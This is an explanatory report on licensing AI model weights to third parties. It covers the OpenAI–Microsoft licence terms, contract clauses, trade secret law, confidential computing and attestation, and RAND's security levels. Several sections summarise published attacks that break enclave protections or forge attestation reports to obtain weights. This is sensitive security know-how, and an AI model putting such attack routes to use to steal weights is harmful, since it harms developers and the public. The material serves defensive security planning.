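When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". OpenAI's decision to license GPT-3 in 2020 therefore applied only to that model.

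By January 2025, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", for use in products such as its assistant Copilot (Microsoft, 2025). The companies have revised the terms twice since then.

| Date | Models and products | Research methods | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Some technologies, if OpenAI chooses | Not mentioned | Microsoft is "preferred partner" |
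| September 2020 | GPT-3 | Not mentioned | Exclusive licence, but OpenAI keeps selling access |
| January 2025 | Through 2030 | Not listed separately | OpenAI's API exclusive to Azure |
| October 2025 | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that comes first | Exclusive licence and API until AGI |
| April 2026 | Through 2032 | Not mentioned | Non-exclusive |

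The October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft accompanied OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) defined research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". That definition excludes weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft's rights to these last longer than its research rights and let it run and adapt OpenAI's models until the end of 2032. Once its research rights end, Microsoft will have no right to learn how OpenAI trains new models.

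However, models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use count as research. So the length of Microsoft's rights to a model's weights depends partly on whether OpenAI decides to release the model. OpenAI's summary doesn't cover models that start as internal tools and later become products.

In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep its licence to models and products but lose exclusivity. The announcement doesn't mention research methods, so the October terms may still apply to them.

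It is also unclear whether AGI still matters to the contract. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that it doesn't, because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". But that phrase covers only the payments. AGI could also end Microsoft's research rights early, and neither company has announced a change to that term.

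AGI was an awkward contract condition because the parties could easily disagree about whether OpenAI had achieved it. According to a report by The Information that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI.

Exclusivity restricted OpenAI as well as Microsoft's competitors. The October 2025 agreement newly allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, and to give US national security customers API access on any cloud. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the exclusive licence was unchanged. Azure would still host all "stateless" API calls to OpenAI's models, including any that resulted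 from the Amazon deal. (A stateless API keeps no memory between requests.)

The exclusive licence lasted two more months. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm's publication, reported that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. Under the April amendment, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud. The trade site PPC Land noted that OpenAI can also grant other companies rights comparable to Microsoft's.

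Microsoft had strong financial reasons to negotiate. Its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026), puts its stake in OpenAI at about 25 percent of the business and its revenue from OpenAI at $24.1 billion for the year to June. Most licensees have no such stake in the developer's success, so the developer needs more detailed terms with them.

### What each clause prevents

Licences for open-weight models are public and deal with some of the same problems as private ones. According to the law firm Cooley's guide for companies, *Unlocking the Weights*, these public licences may limit commercial use, volume and redistribution, and some forbid customers to train competing models. A private licence can add terms that would be pointless for a public file, such as a list of buildings where the weights are allowed.

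A clause on sites and users lists the machines that may hold the weights and the people who may run the model. It forbids the licensee from moving a copy to a subsidiary with weaker security, for example. An auditor could discover a breach by comparing the list with equipment records. The developer might also notice if an unlisted machine requested a decryption key. If the machines never contact the developer, a tip from an employee may be the only warning.

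The licence can't forbid all copying, because every server that runs the model needs a copy and careful administrators keep backups. It can limit the number of stored copies and require a record of each, which helps keep the weights off laptops and forgotten disks. But copying a file doesn't change the original, so an auditor may find no sign that a copy was made unless the storage system logged it.

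Fine-tuning produces new weights that retain most of the original model's abilities. A well-drafted licence applies the same restrictions to these new weights, so that the licensee can't treat them as its own property. The licence may also forbid training that removes the model's refusals. The developer could detect such training by testing a product that the licensee sells to the public, but it would need an audit to find an altered model that only the licensee's staff use.

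Distillation means training another model on the first one's outputs. A ban on distillation prevents the licensee from building a replacement that it could keep after the licence ends. A licensee with its own copy of the weights can generate millions of outputs that the developer never sees. The developer might suspect distillation if a new model shared odd phrases or mistakes with the licensed one, but this is weak evidence, since both models could have learned them from the same public text.

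Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to limits on computing power, which are easier to check because a very large training run requires many chips and a lot of electricity, and both leave records. Under the October 2025 terms, the limits apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. OpenAI described the limits as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

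Sublicensing means passing the licensee's rights to someone else. A cloud host must be able to let its customers send prompts to the model, but the developer will usually want to keep them from receiving copies of the weights. The developer might discover a breach when its model appears in the product of a company it has never dealt with.

Acceptable-use terms forbid purposes such as fraud or weapons development. Detecting a breach requires someone to see the prompts, but many customers want their own copy of the weights so that no outsider can. Some customers also reject such terms, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage restrictions showed. Vague wording can make the terms hard to apply. For example, Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the public summary doesn't define.

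To prevent theft, the licence should specify security measures that an auditor can check, such as encrypted storage or approval by two people before anyone reads the weights. An administrator can't work out what to install from a promise of "reasonable security". Without inspections, the developer may learn of a weakness only after a theft.

The right to audit helps the developer find breaches of most other clauses and discourages the licensee from committing them. Hospitals and banks may not want a supplier's staff near their data, so the parties can appoint an independent auditor who reports only whether the licensee complied. The developer knows immediately if the licensee refuses an audit, but the auditor may never find a machine that the licensee hides.

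An incident clause requires the licensee to report a suspected theft quickly, perhaps within 24 hours, so that it can't investigate privately for weeks while the thief distributes the weights. The deadline should run from the first suspicion, because proof can take months. If the licensee conceals an incident, the developer may learn of it from the police, a regulator or the appearance of the weights online. The licence should also require logging, because a licensee can't report a theft it never notices.

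Update clauses prevent customers from running old versions with known weaknesses. A connected server can report its version automatically, but the developer needs an inspection or a signed statement to check an isolated one. Customers may have good reasons to delay an update. For example, a hospital that has tested one version won't want to replace it immediately.

A termination clause specifies when the licensee must stop using the model, for instance after a fixed date, a serious breach or a takeover by a competitor. The developer can detect continued use if the model runs on a server that has to contact the developer regularly, but not if it runs on an ordinary server. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, but the public summaries don't state whether Microsoft must then delete the weights or stop using models it has fine-tuned from them.

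Finally, the licensee has to return or destroy its copies, so that it can't keep using the model or lose an old disk years later. Sending a file back doesn't remove the sender's copy, so the licensee deletes the weights and a senior employee certifies the deletion in writing. An auditor can confirm that a particular disk is blank, but confirming that no copy exists would require searching every disk, backup and cloud account that the licensee's staff could have used, including any they didn't mention. Searching for the original file would also miss fine-tuned or distilled models. The developer is much better protected if the licensee only ever had encrypted weights, because destroying every copy of the key makes all copies of the weights useless.

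### The law behind the contract

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. If a hospital employee leaks a model, the developer can sue the hospital for breach of contract, but it has no contract claim against a stranger who downloads the file. To act against strangers, the developer needs another legal right, and the main candidates are trade secrecy and copyright.

Trade secret law suits weights well. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has a similar test. A developer can share a secret with a licensee without losing protection, provided the licensee has a duty of confidentiality. Clauses on copying and security can also help show in court that the developer took reasonable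 measures. Under the US law, the developer can also sue someone who acquires the weights and has reason to know they were stolen.

Trade secret protection ends once the information is generally known. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), the association that licensed DVD encryption tried to stop Andrew Bunner from publishing a program that unlocked the disks. A California appeals court held that a preliminary injunction against him was unjustified because the program had already spread across the internet and the information had probably lost its secrecy. A court could reason the same way about a widely downloaded model. The person who leaked it would still be liable, but later downloaders might not be. The developer would have a better case if only a few people obtained the file before it was taken down, which is another reason to require quick notice of incidents.

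Trade secret law allows people to discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering something they obtained lawfully. A licensee might argue that this covers distilling the model, so the developer needs a contract that explicitly bans distillation.

If copyright covers weights, the developer could use it against anyone who copies a leaked file, because copyright doesn't depend on secrecy. But US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about an AI-generated image. People choose a model's architecture, data and training settings, but an algorithm sets the weights, so they may not qualify. A developer could argue that a photographer also makes creative choices and lets a machine record the result, or that the weights are part of a computer program, which copyright can protect.

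The cost of training a model doesn't by itself give the developer copyright in the weights, since the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. Much of the current litigation that Cooley describes is about a separate question, whether developers may train on other people's copyrighted works. A cautious developer would write its licence on the assumption that copyright may not protect the weights.

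Even a developer that wins in court may not recover its losses. Contract damages usually cover losses that were foreseeable and that the developer can prove with reasonable certainty. After a leak, it would have to show how much business it lost. For stolen trade secrets, US courts can award the owner's losses plus any further gains by the thief, or a reasonable royalty. They can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. The parties can agree on damages in advance, but courts may refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty.

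Many licensees could not pay for the loss of a leading model, and their lawyers will ask for a cap on liability. A court order against using or sharing the weights may be worth more to the developer than damages, if the developer gets it before the weights spread.

### A licence for a hospital group

Suppose Alder Vale, an invented group of five hospitals, wants a model to draft discharge letters from patient records that must stay on its premises. It installs six sealed servers that store the weights in encrypted form. Every week, each server has to prove which software it is running before the developer sends it a new key. The licence lasts three years.

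In the table below, "trust" means that the developer relies on Alder Vale's honesty, backed by audits and the threat of a lawsuit.

| Clause | What the parties agree | Technology or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Six listed servers in two named buildings | Technology for the servers, because no others receive keys; trust for the buildings, because the key check doesn't show where a server is |
| Users | Staff of the five hospitals | Trust, because Alder Vale controls the logins |
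| Copying | One encrypted copy per server and one backup | Trust for the number; technology makes extra copies unusable |
| Fine-tuning | Only with the developer's tool on the sealed servers | Technology |
| Distillation | No training of other models on the outputs | Trust, though a daily usage limit would slow it down |
| Sublicensing | No access for partner clinics | Trust |
| Acceptable use | A clinician approves every letter | Trust |
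| Security | Approved software; vetted maintenance staff | Technology for the software; trust for the staff |
| Audit | An independent auditor visits every year and after any incident | Trust |
| Incident notice | Within 24 hours of a suspicion | Technology for some tampering, which the key check can reveal; trust for other incidents |
| Updates | Within 60 days, to allow for clinical tests | Technology, because the developer stops sending keys to old versions |
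| Termination | 90 days to switch to another system | Technology, because the keys stop |
| Destruction | Alder Vale wipes the disks and signs a certificate | Technology makes leftover weights unusable; trust for models trained on saved outputs |

Alder Vale needs protection too. Cooley warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses) from the developer if the model's output infringes copyright or causes harm. Alder Vale could negotiate an indemnity, along with a cap on what it would owe after a leak.

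The weekly keys also pose a risk to Alder Vale, because the developer could withhold them during a billing dispute and stop the model in all five hospitals. The licence could require the developer to keep sending keys until an arbitrator has ruled, but Alder Vale would have to trust it to comply. Readable weights on ordinary servers would remove that risk, but the developer would then have to trust Alder Vale on copying, fine-tuning, updates, termination and destruction as well.

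## How encryption and attestation protect weights on someone else's hardware

Alder Vale's licence relies on servers that can run a model without letting their owner read it. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or a network, but not while the model runs, because the processor has to decrypt them first. Customers have the same problem with their data. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt loses its protection when a model processes it.

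Homomorphic encryption would solve the problem by allowing calculations on data without decrypting it. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, says the method is not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need. Confidential computing, the practical alternative, keeps the decrypted weights inside an isolated part of the machine.

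### From encrypted file to running model

Engineers call this isolated part an enclave. Intel and AMD build support for this isolation into their server processors. Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) can access.

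To deliver a model to Alder Vale, the developer first encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves a key store (a system that uses keys on request, under fixed rules). The encrypted file can then be sent over the internet and stored on ordinary disks.

Next, Alder Vale's server starts the enclave. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The software is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so both sides can inspect it.

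The enclave then creates a temporary public and private key pair. The hardware signs a report, called an attestation, that contains the measurement and the public key, and the enclave sends it to the key store. The key store verifies the signature using the chipmaker's certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved loaders. If both checks succeed, the key store encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. Alder Vale's administrators could intercept this message but couldn't decrypt it, because only the enclave has the private key.

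The enclave can now decrypt the weights and pass them to the graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's recent GPUs have their own protected mode and produce their own signed reports. The weights stay encrypted on the connection between the processor and the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into its private memory and disables the debugging tools that could expose them.

Some AI chips lack such a mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to attach such a chip to the processor's enclave, but warn that this is "not airtight". Another workaround keeps a small part of the calculation in the enclave and sends scrambled weights to an unprotected GPU. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke a scheme of this kind in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes and showed that the attack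 also works on models with 405 billion parameters.

When the server shuts down, the weights should disappear from memory. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the processor's memory key is temporary. Whatever remains in the processor's memory therefore becomes unreadable. The GPU has to clear its own memory. The encrypted file stays on the disk, and someone could keep a copy in the hope that its key leaks or mathematicians break the cipher.

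Developers have so far had to build much of this themselves. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

### What each party has to trust

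The developer has to trust the chipmakers. If someone steals the keys that sign attestation reports, an unprotected machine can pass for a protected one. The developer also has to trust the loader, which handles the readable weights and could leak them through a bug or a hidden function.

The loader that runs may differ from its published source code, so reading the code is not enough. A host that builds the loader could add a function that leaks the weights, and a developer that builds it could add one that leaks prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. Cohere plans to publish the software behind Model Vault, its confidential hosting service, so independent auditors can check it.

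The location of the key store also affects who could decrypt the weights. The developer can rent one from the cloud company that hosts the model, which is convenient, but the host could technically use it to decrypt the weights. An attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could do the same by editing the access rules. A key store on the developer's own machines avoids these problems but is harder to build securely. The developer can also put the key store inside the enclave so the key never leaves protected memory, but this takes the most engineering.

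The developer must also keep the list of approved loaders current. If a retired loader with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker can run that loader, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

The customer relies on the same chips and loader to protect its prompts. It also has to trust the developer to keep releasing keys, since attestation can't guarantee that. A separate company that hosts the server can't watch the program it is running, so it depends on its own review of the loader.

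### Running without a network

An enclave on an air-gapped site cannot contact a key store outside the site, so the developer's key store has to be in the customer's building, where the customer controls its power, disks and clock.

The developer could supply a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds keys, or put the key store in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key store inside one has to run continuously and hold its keys in encrypted memory. After a power cut, someone would have to load the keys again.

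A local key store also needs its own list of approved loaders. When someone finds a flaw in a loader, the developer can stop sending keys to connected customers the same day, but an isolated key store will keep releasing keys to the flawed version until someone physically brings in a new list.

An expiring licence limits how long this can last. The developer signs a file with an end date, and the key store stops releasing the key after that date. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* lists expired authorisation among the events that key-release rules must handle. However, a customer could set the server's clock back or restore a copy of the key store's disk from before the expiry date. A tamper-resistant chip with a counter that only moves forward can reveal both tricks. A simple counter can't measure how long the power has been off, so the developer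 might license a number of running hours instead, or require a newly signed timestamp with every update.

If Alder Vale disconnected its servers, a three-month licence that a technician brings to the site might replace the weekly keys. The developer would then need up to three months to stop the model, instead of up to a week. A late visit could also halt the discharge letters in all five hospitals.

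### What the protection costs in speed

Encryption has little effect on calculations inside a GPU, but it slows the movement of data and instructions in and out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models running with and without protection on a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. With protection, each instruction from the processor to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and traffic between GPUs was 10 to 18 percent slower.

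*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two smaller models on an older GPU in Google's cloud. With protection, the first token took 22 to 28 percent longer to arrive. The paper's headline figures for lost throughput, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, are relative to the slower, protected speed. The table below gives every loss relative to the unprotected speed.

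| GPUs | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, ten mixes of prompt and answer length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
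| Eight B200s, modified software | The same model and answer length | About 3% |
| Eight B200s, modified software | The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |

Most of the largest loss came from software. In protected mode, the standard version of SGLang, an open-source serving program, copied out the result after every token while the GPU waited. Asad and Grunseid moved this copying into the background.

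When a model runs on several GPUs, encryption slows short answers proportionally more than long ones, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. A 500-word discharge letter is perhaps 700 tokens. Judging by the results for answers of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Alder Vale might lose 7 to 10 percent of its throughput on eight B200s.

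Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, but they published their unfavourable results too. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, cites performance losses of 4 to 8 percent on the H100 and notes that nobody has yet measured performance comprehensively.

Neither benchmark covers a model too large for one server. In protected mode, a GPU can't exchange data directly with a network card, so splitting a model across several servers could slow it further. Protected mode also slows loading. In one test, data reached the GPUs at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those rates, GPT-3's weights would take 100 seconds to load instead of 7, which matters little for a server that runs for weeks.

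### When the customer owns the machine

A customer who owns the server can open it. In four recent attacks, researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory.

KU Leuven announced the first attack, Battering RAM, in 2025. The second, WireTap, extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Both worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the WireTap method to DDR5, the current generation. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) then built a cheaper device that can also change what a DDR5 server reads from memory.

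| Attack | What it defeated | Equipment cost | Response from Intel and AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel treats such physical attacks as out of scope |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX attestation on DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The same from Intel |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Both consider it out of scope and plan no fix |
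| DDRop, 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 | $159 in parts | The researchers informed both before publishing |

The interposers connect to the processor's memory, whereas a running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory, inside the same package as the GPU. But a customer could steal the weights without reading GPU memory, by using a stolen attestation key to sign a false report. The developer's key store would then release the data key to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the most important part of this attack by running GPU programs without protection and passing NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer.

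A dishonest customer could also start a virtual machine with a backdoor and use DDRop to replace its measurement with that of an approved loader. TDX would then sign a valid report for the wrong software. An optional TDX setting prevents DDRop from reading other virtual machines' memory, but it may not prevent this forgery. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported that two of the researchers' results needed the default setting, and forging a report was not one of them.

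Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the TEE.fail method applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6. These chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise patterns. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how the chips encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware.

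Chipmakers' decision to exclude physical attacks from their threat models is reasonable for a cloud data centre, where the operator guards the building. It works badly for private licensing on a customer's premises, because the customer controls physical access to the hardware and is also the party the developer is trying to keep away from the weights.

Most of the proposed defences don't help when the organisation managing the machine is itself dishonest. *TEE Anchor*, for example, suggests checking which organisation manages a machine before trusting its report, which stops a stranger from passing off a computer in a garage as a cloud server. Ordinary attestation doesn't even establish where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker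 could silently redirect a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

The developer would get more protection by accepting attestation reports only from individually registered processors. A thief would then have to attack a registered machine, because a key stolen from any other server would be useless. Google collects an attestation key and hardware identifiers from each customer before it installs Gemini, so it could make this check. The developer can also seal the case and send inspectors, or use a server that shuts down when someone tampers with it, as Cirrascale says its Gemini appliance does.

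Some attacks require no physical access. *Mior* (2026) uses only software to read or change memory that SEV-SNP is supposed to protect, or to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. *SKYFALL* lets an administrator's software extract data from protected virtual machines on AMD processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret from which AMD's older EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Chipmakers can often fix software attacks with an update, and the developer can then refuse keys to servers that haven't installed it. But an attacker who already has the attestation secret can make a server falsely report that it is up to date.

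The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims to keep attacks by a machine's owner from being "economically or logically viable". By that standard, current hardware doesn't protect the weights of a leading model from a capable owner, because the equipment for an attack costs under $1,000 and training the model cost hundreds of millions. The attacks still require rare skills, and a company caught carrying one out would face a lawsuit. Alder Vale has neither the staff nor much reason to try. An intelligence agency could have both, and KU Leuven warned that the Battering RAM attack leaves no trace.

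### The designs of Anthropic, Apple and Google

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a reference design, not how Anthropic hosts Claude. It assumes the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the host's operating system and network. It covers only inference (running the finished model), so it leaves out training and insecure backups. It also excludes the security of the connections between GPUs that a large model constantly uses. The paper lists physical attacks among the risks that come with the hardware and says some of these risks may be out of scope, but doesn't specify which.

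The paper also cites a RAND report on securing weights, which calls for dangerous models to run in enclaves protected against physical attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise this protection, so a developer that wanted to meet RAND's standard would have to add its own physical security. Anthropic still considers confidential computing important. In a conference abstract, its deputy security chief, Clinton (2026), called it "the control that protects the control", meaning that models that find software flaws give defenders an advantage only while the models' weights stay secret.

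Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, to protect users' requests. A phone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log, and the servers delete the data after answering. To guard against physical attacks, Apple inspects hardware before installing it and routes requests so that an attacker who compromises one server can't direct a chosen person's data there. But Apple's stated requirements did not include hiding weights from the server's owner, since Apple owned all the servers at the time.

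Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini on Google's TPU chips for tasks that a phone can't handle, and the phone checks an attestation before it sends any data. Because Google makes the chips and runs the data centres, users have to trust its hardware, and Google has no outside host to hide its weights from. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that if a developer decrypts weights only inside such a system, a thief has to defeat the same protections that guard users' prompts.

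Weights are harder to protect on Google's on-premises Gemini server, because the customer owns the machine. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, the server uses SGX for attestation. Chuang and colleagues attacked other software that relies on Intel's attestation, not Google's server. But the server depends on the same Intel technology, and Intel does not claim to protect against the attacks that the server's owner is best placed to carry out.

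## How extra copies change the risk of theft

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so if a partner guards its copy badly, the thief will go there instead of to the developer's well-guarded data centre. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with about 30 experts, lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the ways to steal a model.

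Possible thieves include criminals, rival companies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees and intelligence agencies. Running a stolen model also requires knowing its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

### What another site adds

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, and attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. RAND doesn't work out what happens when the number of sites grows, but another site can add something in every category:

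| RAND's category | What another site can add |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | More machines that someone has to keep updated |
| Compromising credentials | The host's administrators, whose passwords and keys an attacker can steal |
| Undermining the access control system | A second login or key system with its own flaws |
| Bypassing the main security system | A forgotten backup or a badly configured disk |
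| AI-specific attacks | Another place to question the model and copy its behaviour, perhaps with weaker monitoring |
| Unusual access to data or networks | More cables to tap and more equipment that leaks signals |
| Physical access | Another building, with its own guards and visitors |
| Supply chain | The host's suppliers of hardware, software and services |
| Human intelligence | More people to bribe, threaten or recruit |

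Suppliers can be a risk even if they have nothing to do with computing. RAND cites the theft of financial information on 110 million customers of Target, a US retailer, by attackers who got into the network through the heating and air-conditioning system. At a bank in London, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that record keystrokes. Some thieves use force. Robbers at a data facility in Chicago incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. It was the facility's fourth break-in within two years.

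A site in another country also puts a copy within reach of that country's government. RAND warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, armed soldiers broke into data centres across the country. A government with working courts would be more likely to order the host to open a machine, and it might forbid the host to tell the developer. A host that holds the decryption keys can easily comply. If the developer keeps the keys abroad, the government has to attack the hardware or pressure the developer.

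Some sites add much less risk than others. A sealed server prevents most of the host's administrators from reading the weights, and a large cloud company probably guards its buildings better than a small developer could. An ordinary server in a licensee's office adds the most risk, because the weights are readable and few people there work on security.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should stop that level's group and all weaker ones.

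| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs; encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, not laptops; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, insiders | A few central storage locations; several people must approve each new copy |
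| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users |

These security levels are benchmarks, not a certification scheme. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

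RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no third-party service to access the weights. Read literally, that rule is hard to reconcile with a service like Bedrock, where AWS's software decrypts and runs Claude. The benchmark also lets only 20 people make copies, and calls for machines that the developer doesn't share with other organisations, in a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. For SL4, RAND suspected that standard cloud services would not be good enough, though a more specialised one might be.

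RAND included on-premises deployment by a separate organisation among the environments it considered, so it can't have meant to rule out all such arrangements. It also requires any supplier that could reach sensitive material to match the developer's security. The practical test is therefore whether the host meets the security level that the developer has set for itself. If a developer at SL4 licenses a model's weights to a company at SL2, that model has only SL2 security.

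In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a purpose-built facility could now reach it with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This design could suit a government licensee with one important site, but not a cloud company that wants to offer the model in dozens of regions.

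Other guidance is still in development. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first revision of a standard for the top level, and is meant to be something operators can update and use without losing too much productivity. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from the US standards agency NIST, looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map these centres' supply chains, discourage them from buying components from China, and require them to report incidents.

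A site's security level can also fall even if nothing at the site changes. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* predicts that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. A licensee that can keep out criminal groups when it signs a three-year contract may be unable to do so by the end of it.

Hosting can also expose a model's architecture, which engineers may learn when they adapt serving software to a new model. RAND considers architecture harder to protect than weights because a person can leave with it in their head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar framework to this kind of knowledge and warns that some protective measures might need government support and years of preparation.

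### The odds with 20 sites

Suppose a developer's weights are at 20 sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year. The 1 percent is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If the sites are independent, the chance that no copy is stolen that year is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent in one year and 45 percent over a three-year licence.

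Many real sites run the same software, so their risks are not independent. If each site's entire 1 percent risk came from a possible flaw in software they all ran, either all the sites would be vulnerable or none would. The chance of a theft would then be 1 percent, however many sites there were.

More realistically, each site has some risks of its own and shares others with the rest. Suppose that, in addition to each site's own 1 percent annual risk, there is a 2 percent chance each year that attackers find a flaw in the serving software. The chance of at least one theft rises only slightly, to about 20 percent, but the chance that all 20 sites become vulnerable in the same year rises from practically zero to 2 percent. The developer would then have no safe site to move customers to during repairs. A single update can fix the flaw at every site that installs it, though.

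The risk can also vary widely between sites. If 19 sites each have a 0.1 percent chance of a theft and a twentieth has a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one theft is about 12 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the twentieth site. The developer would reduce the risk far more by fixing or dropping that host than by improving the other 19.

### How limits on outgoing data help

A thief who breaks into a server over the network still has to transfer the weights out. Large models take up a lot of space, so a slow connection can delay the theft. Transferring one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

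| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 9 days |

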